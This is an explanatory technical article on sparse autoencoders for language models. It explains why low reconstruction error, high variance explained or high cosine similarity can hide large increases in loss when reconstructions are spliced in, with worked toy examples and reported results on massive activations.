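# Reconstruction Fidelity and Feature Faithfulness in Sparse Autoencoders: Why a Low-Error Autoencoder Can Still Break a Model's Text

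## What happens when a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction replaces a model's activations?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that takes an internal activation of a larger network, rewrites it as a short list of active components, and rebuilds an approximate copy of the activation from that list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, train SAEs on language models hoping that people will be able to understand the components, unlike the raw activations. The copy is almost never exact. When the language model continues its computation from the copy, its predictions usually get worse, sometimes by more than one would expect from how close the copy is to the original.

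### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence.

The usual score for the predictions is cross-entropy loss. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the loss at that position is −ln p, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The loss on a whole text is the average over its positions. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of one half gives 0.69 nats, and a probability of 1% gives 4.6. Changes in loss are easier to interpret than absolute values. A rise of 0.1 nats means the model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the right token has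 dropped by about a tenth, and a rise of 1 nat means it has dropped to 37% of what it was.

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. At each token position, the layers update a vector called the residual stream, which starts as a learned vector for the token. Every layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at a single position. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the stream as a shared communication channel, where each head and MLP takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. Because these outputs are added together, any component can influence any later one. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the stream at each position is a vector of 2,304 numbers.

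### Superposition

Most of those numbers, and most neurons in an MLP, do not stand for a single thing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Such a neuron is called *polysemantic*.

The leading explanation comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Suppose a model represents each feature (each variable it computes with) as a direction in activation space. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones it can hold grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store many more features than it has dimensions if some interference is acceptable, since a readout along one direction also picks up a little of its neighbours. This arrangement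 is called superposition. It is useful when features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input, because features that rarely occur together rarely interfere.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

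*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three features placed in a plane at 120° to one another. If only one is active, the readouts for the other two are negative, and setting negative values to zero recovers the input exactly. If all three are active at equal strength, their vectors cancel to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no active features.

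It is less certain how far real language models behave like this. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about generalising from their toy networks, and polysemantic neurons alone are not conclusive evidence. As Shi and colleagues point out, even two perpendicular features will make every neuron respond to both if the pair sits at 45° to the neuron axes. There is no particular reason for features in the residual stream to line up with the axes. Either way, finding the features requires looking for directions rather than reading off coordinates.

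### The autoencoder

Researchers use SAEs to find those directions without knowing in advance what they stand for. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) assumes that each activation is a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large unknown set, the model's features. The goal is to learn a dictionary of vectors that includes a close match for every feature.

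Write x for the activation. The encoder turns it into a code z, and the decoder turns the code into a reconstruction x̂:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here the W's are matrices and the b's are constant vectors, all learned in training, and σ is a function that sets most entries of z to zero. Each entry of z is a *latent*. Each latent has its own decoder direction, a column of W_dec, which the decoder adds to the reconstruction in proportion to the latent's value. An SAE has far more latents than the activation has dimensions. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives a hypothetical example in which an SAE might rebuild the activation on "me" in "Sally threw the ball to me" from three latents, one each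 for personal pronouns, indirect objects and playing sports.

The training loss has two parts:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂ over all coordinates. The second term, S(z), penalises codes that use many latents, and λ sets its weight relative to the error. Without some pressure towards sparsity, the SAE could copy x through a dense code and reveal nothing about the structure of x. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses the same encoder, decoder and two-part loss.

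Designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The original design uses ReLU for σ, which sets negative values to zero, and adds an L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' values, which pushes weak positive values to zero as well. TopK keeps the k largest values and zeroes the rest, so it needs no penalty. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, zeroes values below it and leaves values above it unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained it with a penalty on L0, the number of active latents. The newer designs respond to a known fault of the L1 penalty, which penalizes the size of a latent's value as well as its being active. This shrinks the values of latents that should be active and makes the reconstruction worse.

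By design, this loss trades some reconstruction accuracy for sparsity. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that, for a given training method and dictionary size, one typically cannot make the code sparser without losing accuracy. The loss also contains no term for what the language model does next. Squared error penalizes an error of a given length equally in every direction, whether or not the later layers use that direction.

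### One splice, step by step

Splicing puts the reconstruction to work inside the model. SAELens' *Usage Guide*, the manual of an open-source library for training and running SAEs, has code for doing this to Gemma 2 2B with a publicly available SAE of about 16,000 latents, trained on the residual stream at layer 12. The procedure runs:

1. Feed a text to the model and run it through layer 12. Each token position now has its own vector x of 2,304 numbers.
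2. Pass each x through the encoder, which returns about 16,000 values, nearly all of them zero.
3. Pass that code through the decoder, which returns x̂, again 2,304 numbers.
4. Overwrite x with x̂ in the residual stream.
5. Run the remaining layers as usual and read off the next-token probabilities.

Splicing in the reconstruction changes neither the model's weights nor the SAE's. To measure its effect, one scores the same text with and without the splice and subtracts the loss without it from the loss with it. The difference, in nats per token, is the *splice cost*. The subtraction is necessary because, as Gao and colleagues observe, the model would still have its ordinary cross-entropy even with a perfect reconstruction. The splice cost is rarely negligible. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) report in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* that even SAEs trained using the language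 model's gradients raised the loss significantly when spliced in.

The effect of the replacement depends a good deal on where it is made. Some SAEs reconstruct the output of a single MLP or attention block, which leaves the rest of the residual stream unchanged. Replacing the residual stream itself at every position leaves no such bypass. Gurnee (2024) points out in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* that the stream is the sum of everything earlier layers have added to it, so replacing it amounts to replacing the model's whole computation up to that layer.

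### Putting the error back

The *SAE error* is whatever the reconstruction missed, ε = x − x̂. Add it to the reconstruction and the original returns:

x̂ + ε = x

Adding the error term to the SAE's reconstruction gives the later layers exactly the vector they would have received without the SAE, so they produce the same probabilities. SAELens has an option to do this, which keeps the latents available for inspection. If the error term is set to zero, the later layers receive only the reconstruction.

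Adding the error term ε = x − x̂ back to an SAE's reconstruction x̂ gives the original activations x by definition, however bad the SAE is. An SAE that returned only zeros would have ε = x and would still "restore" the model perfectly, so the restored output is no evidence that the latents are any good. But because the spliced run differs from the intact run only in leaving out ε, that omission accounts for the entire increase in loss. If the loss jumps, the latents and their decoder directions have failed to capture something that the later layers use.

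In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trace how a model produces a particular behaviour by treating both the latents and the errors as parts of its computation. In the SAEs they trained on Pythia-70M, a very small research model, the errors made up between 1% and 15% of the activations' variance. Deleting the residual-stream errors nonetheless severely disrupted the model on a subject-verb agreement task. Deleting the errors at the MLP and attention outputs did less harm, as one would expect if the rest of the stream bypasses those sites.

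The error also appears to have structure. According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, a simple linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm. This is a problem for explaining a model in terms of the autoencoder's latents. As *What is the functional role of SAE errors* points out, the error term is unlabeled and not sparse, so an explanation that relies on it leaves part of the model's computation unexplained.

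### Fidelity and faithfulness

An SAE can be "good" in several senses, and it can do well in one while doing badly in another. *Reconstruction fidelity* is how close x̂ is to x as a vector, which squared error, variance explained and cosine similarity all measure. *Behavioural fidelity* is how closely the spliced model's outputs match the original's, measured by splice cost or by how far the whole distribution over next tokens moves. *Feature faithfulness* is whether the latents correspond to the features the model itself computes with.

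A toy activation with four coordinates, x = (8, 6, 0, 1), is enough to show the difference between reconstruction error and its effect on the model's output. Suppose the later layers choose between "are" and "is" using only the fourth coordinate, and the score for "are" exceeds the score for "is" by four times that coordinate. The gap is then 4, which gives "are" a probability of 98%. If "are" is the right word, the loss is 0.02 nats.

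An SAE that returns (8, 6, 0, 0) for x has a squared error of 1, which is less than 1% of x's squared length of 101. The cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.995. But when this reconstruction replaces x, the gap between the scores becomes zero. The model, which was nearly certain of one word, now gives each word a probability of one half, and the loss is 0.69 nats.

Another SAE returns (8, 6, 1, 1). Its squared error is again 1 and its cosine similarity is again 0.995, but the error is in the third coordinate, which doesn't affect the choice, so the output stays the same. We therefore can't distinguish the harmless SAE from the harmful one by squared error or cosine similarity.

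The training loss can even favour the harmful one. Say that the penalty is λ for each active latent. An extra latent for the fourth coordinate would remove a squared error of 1 and add λ to the penalty. Whenever λ is greater than 1, the loss is lower without that latent, however much the later layers depend on it. (How often the errors of real SAEs fall in directions that matter is an empirical question, and toy vectors cannot answer it.)

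Feature faithfulness is separate from both reconstruction error and the effect on the model's output. Suppose that the model treats the first two coordinates as distinct variables, but that in the SAE's training text they always rise and fall together in the ratio 8 to 6. A single latent pointing along (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), with a value of 10, captures both. With a second latent for the fourth coordinate, the reconstruction and the output are perfect, but the first latent blends two variables that the model keeps apart. Conversely, an SAE with one accurate latent for each of the first two coordinates and none for the fourth has found only true features, but its reconstruction still disrupts the model's choice of verb. Gao and colleagues give the limiting case of an infinitely wide SAE that activates one latent at a time. It could give every possible activation its own latent and reconstruct everything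 exactly, yet contain no structure.

Shi and colleagues make similar distinctions when they grade claims about features. "Functional substitution" means that the model behaves the same when it runs on the reconstruction. "Identification" means that researchers have recovered the feature directions themselves. "Mechanistic faithfulness" means that a feature-based explanation predicts what happens under changes it was not fitted to. They stress that a substitute can preserve behaviour without reproducing the original computation.

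Much of the literature uses terms more loosely, and "faithful" causes the most confusion. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call a decomposition faithful when its approximation error is small. Marks and colleagues define faithfulness as the share of the model's performance on a task that remains when they keep only the chosen parts of its computation. Gurnee's introduction uses "faithful" for closeness of the vectors, for preservation of the next-token probabilities, and for a decomposition that captures the model's true causal variables. From here on, *fidelity* refers to vectors or outputs, with an adjective to specify which, and *faithfulness* refers only to features.

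## What do error, variance explained and cosine similarity measure, and what do they miss?

The quickest way to judge an SAE is to compare its reconstructions with the original activations, since this needs no further run of the language model. Five scores are common. Write x̄ for the mean activation, d for the number of coordinates and E[·] for an average over tokens:

- mean squared error (MSE) = E[‖x − x̂‖²] / d
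- fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) = E[‖x − x̂‖²] / E[‖x − x̄‖²]
- variance explained, or R² = 1 − FVU
- relative error norm = E[‖x − x̂‖ / ‖x‖]
- cosine similarity = E[x · x̂ / (‖x‖ ‖x̂‖)]

MSE depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation and reconstruction doubled in length, MSE would quadruple, although the SAE would be no worse. Later layers tend to have longer activations, so MSE varies a lot across layers and model sizes, as *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) notes. Papers also calculate MSE differently. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) leaves out the division by d, which makes the figure 2,304 times larger for Gemma 2 2B.

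FVU removes the scale by comparing the SAE with one that returns the mean activation, x̄, for every token. Returning the mean gives an FVU of 1, perfect reconstruction gives 0, and an SAE that does worse than the mean scores above 1. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* uses a variant whose numerator is the variance of the error instead of its mean square. A constant error has no variance, so an SAE whose reconstructions were all off by the same vector would still get 100% variance explained.

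Relative error and cosine similarity normalise each token separately, so every token has the same weight. FVU sums squared distances over all tokens before dividing, so a token whose activation is 100 times farther from the mean than a typical token's contributes 10,000 times as much to the denominator.

MSE and variance explained are popular partly because they are precise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compared how much each score differs between four SAE designs with how much it varies between checkpoints of one training run. The ratio was 14.2 for both MSE and variance explained, against 10.4 for a score based on the model's next-token distribution and 8.4 for one based on its loss. Low noise doesn't show that a score measures the right thing, though. Even a small error can remove what the later layers need, as in the toy choice between "are" and "is", so it is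 easy to read too much into a high variance explained. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes a value of 0.9978, on activations from an image model, to indicate that the SAE preserves most of the information.

### How large an error does a cosine of 0.95 allow?

Cosine similarities sound better than they are. To convert one into an error, expand the squared distance between the two vectors, with θ for the angle between them:

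‖x − x̂‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖x̂‖² − 2 ‖x‖ ‖x̂‖ cos θ

Now divide by ‖x‖² and write r for the ratio of lengths, ‖x̂‖ / ‖x‖:

(relative error)² = 1 + r² − 2r cos θ

If the two vectors are equally long, r is 1 and the relative error is √(2 − 2 cos θ). A cosine of 0.95 then gives a relative error of √0.1, so the error vector is about 32% as long as the activation. A cosine of 0.99 gives 14%, and a 1% error requires a cosine of 0.99995.

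For a given angle θ between x and x̂, the error is smallest when r, the length of x̂ divided by the length of x, equals cos θ. The error is then sin θ, or 31% for a cosine of 0.95, so rescaling a reconstruction that has the same length as x reduces the error only slightly. But if an L1 penalty shrinks x̂ to 80% of the length of x, the error at the same cosine rises to 35%. Cosine similarity cannot detect this shrinkage because it ignores length.

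### Massive activations

Variance explained has a different weakness, caused by a few extreme values in the residual stream. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes these *massive activations* as near-constant values that appear in a few fixed dimensions, mostly at the first token of a text or at delimiters. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that they are 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical magnitude and that they appear in dimensions 447, 378 and 138 of GPT-2, an older and smaller OpenAI model. They accompany *attention sinks*, early tokens that receive a large share of attention despite carrying little meaning.

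A single such token can dominate a text's activations. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* for the matrix formed by stacking the activations of one text. Let M be the squared length of the first token's activation, R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and α (between 0 and 1) a measure of how closely the others line up with the first. The matrix has a total squared length of M + R, and at least M + αR of it lies along the dominant direction. When M is far larger than R, nearly all of the squared length lies along that one direction, whatever the other tokens contain.

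Their theorem concerns activations measured from zero, whereas FVU measures from the mean. Subtracting the mean does little to reduce the effect of extreme tokens when they are rare. Suppose one coordinate is 1,000 on one token in a hundred and zero on the rest. Its variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000², or 9,900. Suppose the other coordinates have a total variance of 100. An SAE that reconstructed the extreme coordinate exactly and returned the mean for everything else would have an FVU of 100 / 10,000, or 1%. It would explain 99% of the variance even though it produced only two different outputs, one for the extreme tokens and one for all the others.

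### Splitting the variance in two

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much this happens in real models. They used the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which the activations vary most. Here, w₁ is PC1's share of the total variance, and *content* means everything perpendicular to PC1.

Any error vector splits into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it, and by Pythagoras the squared lengths of the parts add up. The variance splits in the same way. Write FVU_PC1 for the squared error along PC1 divided by the variance along PC1, and FVU_content for the same ratio in the remaining directions. If the total variance is 1, the squared error along PC1 is w₁ FVU_PC1 and the squared error elsewhere is (1 − w₁) FVU_content. Hence

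FVU_total = w₁ FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) FVU_content

If the SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, the first term vanishes, and

FVU_content / FVU_total ≈ 1 / (1 − w₁)

With w₁ at 90%, the content error is ten times the reported one. With w₁ at 99%, it is a hundred times.

For Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, w₁ is 99.888%, which gives a factor of about 890. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on it explain 99.96% of the total variance (an FVU of 0.00037) but leave 33% of the content variance unexplained. The approximation held to within 0.2% in every model they measured, because error along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of the total error.

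They used ten models from five families. For each model, they collected residual stream activations from the middle of the model on five million tokens of Wikipedia text, cut into passages of at most 128 tokens, and trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents and a dictionary four times as wide as the activation. For most models, they trained five SAEs with different random seeds. These dictionaries are small and were trained on little text, so the absolute errors are weak evidence of what a large, well-trained SAE could reach, but the decomposition doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary or the amount of training text.

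For nine of the models they also measured the splice cost, with one seed each and about 18,000 predictions per model:

| Model | PC1's share of variance (%) | Variance explained (%) | Content variance unexplained (%) | Splice cost (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9 | 99.6 | 14.1 | 0.081 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9 | 98.0 | 11.3 | 0.176 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1 | 99.0 | 14.9 | 0.159 |
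| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2 | 99.1 | 22.7 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5 | 98.7 | 28.4 | 0.238 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 99.2 | 25.5 | 0.089 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 99.96 | 33.0 | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6 | 95.3 | 20.8 | 0.089 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3 | 93.3 | 21.7 | 0.080 |

Of the nine SAEs, the one for Gemma-2-9B explains the least variance, yet splicing it in raises the model's loss the least, tied with GPT-2's. The SAE for Qwen explains the most variance but causes the fourth-largest loss increase, enough to lower the typical probability of the right token by 11%. So variance explained doesn't predict which of these models the splice will harm most. Content FVU doesn't predict this well either. The SAE for Pythia-70M has the lowest content FVU in the table and the second-largest loss increase. Content FVU corrects one distortion by leaving out PC1, but it still measures distance between vectors.

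### Why the "most important" latents changed from run to run

Massive activations also distort a common way of choosing latents to study, which ranks them by how much the loss rises when one latent is set to zero in the reconstruction. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and the three larger Pythia models, Delisle and Tan found that the top-ranked latents were less reproducible than the dictionary as a whole, although one would expect them to be the most reproducible. They counted a latent as shared if an SAE trained with another seed had a latent whose decoder direction matched it with a cosine of at least 0.7. Across whole dictionaries, 47–63% of latents were shared, compared with only 4–13% of the top 50. The two Gemma models, where PC1 is least dominant, did not show this pattern, and 87% and 92% of their top 50 latents were shared.

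The explanation is that a TopK SAE can build PC1 in infinitely many ways. Let v be the PC1 direction and suppose that the activation has a component a along it. One latent pointing along v can supply this component. So can two latents pointing along

cos θ v + sin θ u  and  cos θ v − sin θ u

where u is any direction perpendicular to v. If each latent takes the value a / (2 cos θ), the sideways parts cancel and the pair reproduces the component exactly. TopK limits only the number of active latents, so as long as the budget allows two, it gives no reason to prefer one solution over another. Different seeds end up with different sets, which Delisle and Tan call tiles. They found 38 to 106 in each model.

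Setting one latent in the pair to zero leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled. The resulting squared error off PC1 is a² tan² θ / 4, which grows without limit as θ approaches 90°. A latent can therefore rank as important solely because removing it exposes this error. To check this, Delisle and Tan deleted only the sideways part of each top latent, leaving the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In four of the affected models, this alone reproduced 88–100% of the rise in loss.

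A penalty on the latents' values breaks the tie, since the pair needs a total value of a / cos θ and a single aligned latent needs only a. When they added such a penalty to TopK on GPT-2, sharing among the top 50 rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or error. The choice of test matters as well. When they replaced a latent's nonzero values with other values typical of that latent, instead of with zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 were shared even without the penalty. In Pythia-1.4B, the same change brought sharing only to 27.5%, so zeroing is not the whole story. (How far latents in general depend on the seed is a wider question about feature faithfulness.)

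### Taking the component out before training

Delisle and Tan propose a repair that they call *bypass*:

1. Subtract the mean from the training activations and compute PC1.
2. Remove each activation's component along PC1.
3. Train the SAE on what is left.
4. When splicing, add the mean and the original PC1 component back to the SAE's output.

The last step is essential because the models use PC1. When Delisle and Tan fixed the PC1 component at its average value, Qwen's loss rose from 2.6 to 8.4 nats and Llama-3.1-8B's from 2.6 to 4.6. But fixing it at the average for each token *position* did not measurably raise Llama's loss, and raised GPT-2's by only 0.004 nats. In those two models, PC1 accounts for 97% of the variance but gives the later layers little information beyond whether a token comes first.

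With bypass, sharing among the top 50 latents rose to between 73% and 99.5% in every affected model. Content error fell by 34% in Qwen but by less than 5% in the other eight models in the table. The splice cost fell by 44% in Qwen, from 0.115 to 0.065 nats, and by 0.6–11% in the others. Bypass probably helps by freeing latents to represent the content. On tokens with massive activations, the standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen used about 63 of their 64 active latents on directions partly aligned with PC1, leaving almost none for the content. Bypass uses one extra number per token, the PC1 component. Cutting the active latents to 63 to compensate preserved 68–80% of the improvement in content error in three models and 99% in Qwen.

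With bypass, between 11% and 28% of the content variance is still unexplained, and in most models whole dictionaries share no more latents than before. Total FVU also remains misleading. In Qwen it is 0.00024 under bypass, while content FVU is 0.22, so reporting only the total understates the unexplained share of content variance by a factor of about 900.

Someone with an existing SAE can avoid retraining by leaving latents aligned with PC1 out of the importance ranking. Delisle and Tan tested the standard and filtered rankings by choosing five latents from the top 50 of each and editing them to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are". Edits based on the standard ranking never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. With the filtered ranking, they succeeded in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases respectively, about as often as with bypass.

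### Which released SAEs are affected?

Most people use SAEs that someone else has trained, and the reported score reflects content error more accurately for some of these than for others. Delisle and Tan computed the ratio of content FVU to total FVU for several public collections. A ratio near 1 means that the reported score is close to the score on content. The median was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope (Google's SAEs for Gemma 2), Llama Scope and the GPT-2 SAEs that Gao and colleagues released at OpenAI, although some Gemma Scope SAEs reached 1.6. The median was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and, when the evaluation included every token, 99 for Qwen Scope. A Pythia-160M SAE had a ratio of about 1.5.

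The differences come largely from how each group treats extreme tokens. OpenAI's SAEs rescale each activation to the same length before encoding it. For the same SAE, the ratio is 1.03 on the rescaled activations and 10.9 on the original ones. The ratio also depends on the length of the test passages. For the Pythia-160M SAE, it is 8 with 128-token passages and 1.5 with passages of about 2,000 tokens, where first tokens are rarer.

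Qwen Scope's developers dropped extreme activations from the training data. If the evaluation drops them too, which removes about 0.8% of tokens, the ratio at the early and middle layers is about 1.03. If it keeps them, one of these SAEs at layer 18 has a squared error on the content of all tokens that is 21 times the content variance. Yet its variance explained is higher on all tokens (77%) than on ordinary tokens (67%), because the variance along PC1 is so large that even this error is modest by comparison.

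A benchmark can avoid the problem by excluding such tokens. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard evaluation suite, masks the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text because some existing SAEs are not trained on them. How much this helps depends on the model. Delisle and Tan report that excluding the first position lowers PC1's share from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. The share falls only from 96% to 92% in Pythia-1.4B, and it stays above 99% in Qwen-2.5-7B, since massive activations also occur at later positions.

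Leaving tokens out of the score is also risky if the splice still includes them. Delisle and Tan trained GPT-2 SAEs without the extreme tokens. These SAEs had slightly lower content error on ordinary tokens than the standard SAEs, but they raised the model's loss to 5.3 nats when spliced in at every token, compared with 4.1 for the standard ones. Only about 1.4% of GPT-2's tokens are extreme, but later tokens attend to them.

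### Does variance explained rise while the loss gets worse?

The research log *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, from February 2026, reports the same inflation in 36 TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. The SAEs cover three depths and six levels of sparsity, and each was trained on 10 million tokens. In the middle layer, with eight active latents, variance explained was 81% in the smaller model and 96% in the larger, but splicing raised the smaller model's loss by 66% and the larger model's by 77%. At all six levels of sparsity, the larger model had both higher variance explained and a larger percentage increase in loss.

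In the log, Pythia-410M got the better score because its variance was 18 times larger. Its squared error per token was also larger, by 3.7 times (161 against 44), but it was a smaller fraction of the variance. Nearly all that variance lies along one direction. The log includes a participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the variance is effectively spread over. In Pythia-410M it falls from 112 at layer 4 to 2.0 at layer 5, where Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues saw massive activations emerge in the same model, and it is 1.18 at layer 12. A ratio of 1.18 implies that PC1 holds between 85% and 92% of the variance. If the SAE reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, as those of Delisle and Tan did, the 4% of variance it left unexplained would be between 26% and 50% of the content, meaning the variance outside PC1.

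The claim about the loss is much less certain. The log has one SAE per condition, so its confidence intervals reflect variation in the test text but not between training runs. Even without training variation, the intervals for the two models overlap at eight latents. A second sweep added Pythia-160M, and every pair of intervals in its middle-layer results overlapped. The ordering by size also did not hold at 32 latents and above. Repeating the eight-latent condition in the second sweep changed the rise in loss by about three percentage points for each model, which is as large as most of the differences between models at 32 latents or more.

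After longer training, on 100 million tokens with 32 latents, the order reversed, with spliced loss 10% above normal in Pythia-70M and 8% in Pythia-410M. Undertraining had hurt the larger model's SAE more. In the original runs, about half of its latents never fired, compared with 38% of the smaller model's, but after the longer training nearly all latents in both fired. With eight latents and 50 million tokens, the increase in loss for Pythia-70M fell from 66% to 33%, while variance explained rose only from 81% to 86%. The log has no matching run for Pythia-410M, so it is unknown whether the original effect survives longer training at that sparsity.

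Delisle and Tan's measurements of degradation from splicing don't support a general trend with model size either. From Pythia-70M to Pythia-1.4B, variance explained rises and the degradation falls. At 6.9B, variance explained dips and the degradation more than doubles. The inflation of R² follows from arithmetic and will occur wherever one direction dominates, but the idea that splicing degrades larger models more rests on SAEs that had not finished learning.

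### When cosine similarity is misleading too

The log's recommendation of cosine similarity and relative error over R² is based on the results at eight latents, where Pythia-410M had the worst reconstruction of the three models by both measures and by the loss. Its cosine was 0.81, compared with 0.86 for Pythia-70M and 0.87 for Pythia-160M. The agreement between cosine and loss makes sense, since a rare token with an enormous activation counts only once in an average of cosines. But even at eight latents, Pythia-160M did worse than Pythia-70M by the loss, despite its slightly higher cosine. At 32 latents, Pythia-160M had the best cosine of the three and the worst relative loss.

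Cosine similarity also fails when a few dimensions are large on *every* token. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) split the cosine between two vectors into one term per dimension, then averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens in GPT-2 and three other early language models. In GPT-2's final layer, two random tokens had an average cosine of 0.885, and three of the 768 dimensions accounted for 97% of that average. In the second-to-last layer of another model, XLNet, one dimension accounted for more than 99% of an average cosine of 0.98.

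They then set single dimensions to zero and measured how much the models' predictions changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominate the cosine had hardly any effect, so a high cosine may reflect coordinates that the model hardly uses at that point. Some dominant directions do matter, as the damage from fixing PC1 in the middle of Qwen shows.

Timkey and van Schijndel compared tokens with each other and did not study SAEs, but their finding also matters for reconstructions. Suppose the mean activation x̄ accounts for 90% of each activation's squared length. An SAE that returned x̄ for every input would have a cosine similarity of √0.9, or about 0.95, but an FVU of 1. A reconstruction's cosine similarity therefore means little unless it is compared with the one x̄ alone would achieve, which is high in GPT-2's final layer.

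To correct for this, they standardise each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Cosines between words then matched human similarity ratings better in almost all layers. Delisle and Tan tried a stronger version, called whitening, on SAEs. Whitening rescales the activations so that the principal components have roughly equal variance. In Qwen, training on whitened activations cut content error by 39% and lowered the spliced loss from 2.50 to 2.46 nats. In GPT-2, it cut content error by 1.6% but raised the spliced loss from 4.11 to 4.14 nats.

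## How is the damage to the model's predictions measured?

To measure the damage to a model's predictions, researchers run the model again with the reconstruction spliced in. This run is necessary because squared error doesn't reliably predict the damage, though it sometimes does within a single SAE design. When Gao and colleagues varied only the dictionary size of their TopK SAEs, keeping the number of active latents fixed, the damage followed a clean power law in the squared error. The relationship no longer held when they changed the number of active latents after training. In GPT-2, their TopK SAEs also did less damage than other designs with the same squared error.

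Four measures of damage are common. Write p(v) for the probability that the original model gives to token v, q(v) for the spliced model's, y for the token that actually came next, and L for an average loss:

- splice cost = E[ln p(y) − ln q(y)] = L_spliced − L_original
- loss recovered = (L_zero − L_spliced) / (L_zero − L_original)
- KL divergence = E[Σ p(v) ln(p(v) / q(v))], summing over the vocabulary
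- top-1 agreement = the share of positions where p and q have the same most likely token

L_zero is the loss when a vector of zeros replaces the activation. Researchers often use *delta loss* or *delta cross-entropy* for the increase in loss when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activation. They normally compute all these measures on existing text, so the model never has to continue from its own output.

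### Nats and perplexity

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Adding c nats to the loss multiplies perplexity by e^c. A splice therefore raises perplexity by 11% if it adds 0.1 nats to the loss, 65% if it adds 0.5 nats, and 172% if it adds 1 nat.

Early SAEs did a lot of damage by this measure. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues found that splicing a reconstruction into the residual stream of Pythia-70M raised perplexity from 25 to 40, a factor of 1.6, which is equivalent to a 0.47 nat increase in loss. The SAE that Delisle and Tan trained on the same model in 2026 raised the loss by 0.176 nats, a factor of 1.19 in perplexity. The two tests used different SAE designs and different text, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the progress.

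The increase in loss from splicing in the autoencoder's reconstruction is averaged over tokens, so it doesn't show how the damage is distributed. An increase of 0.1 nats could mean 0.1 nats at every token, or 10 nats at one token in a hundred and none at the rest. Improvements at some tokens also cancel out damage at others, so a splice could change the predictions a great deal without changing the average loss.

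### Why loss recovered looks so good

Suppose a model has a loss of 2 nats. Splicing in an SAE's reconstruction raises the loss to 3, and zeroing the activation raises it to 13. Loss recovered is then (13 − 3) / (13 − 2), or 91%, even though the reconstruction has raised perplexity from about 7 to 20.

The score is high because zeroing the residual stream does so much damage. It deletes everything the earlier layers computed, including which token is at each position, and gives the later layers a vector unlike any in the model's training. A loss of 13 nats is worse than the loss from giving every token the same probability, which is ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats, for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

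Almost any SAE looks good against a baseline loss of 13 nats. Suppose that predicting each token from its overall frequency, ignoring context, gives a loss of 7 nats. An SAE that reduced the model to this would still recover (13 − 7) / 11, or 55%, of the loss. The percentage also depends on the choice of baseline. If the baseline instead replaced the activation with its mean and had a loss of 8 nats, the SAE that recovered 91% would recover only 83%, even though it did the same damage.

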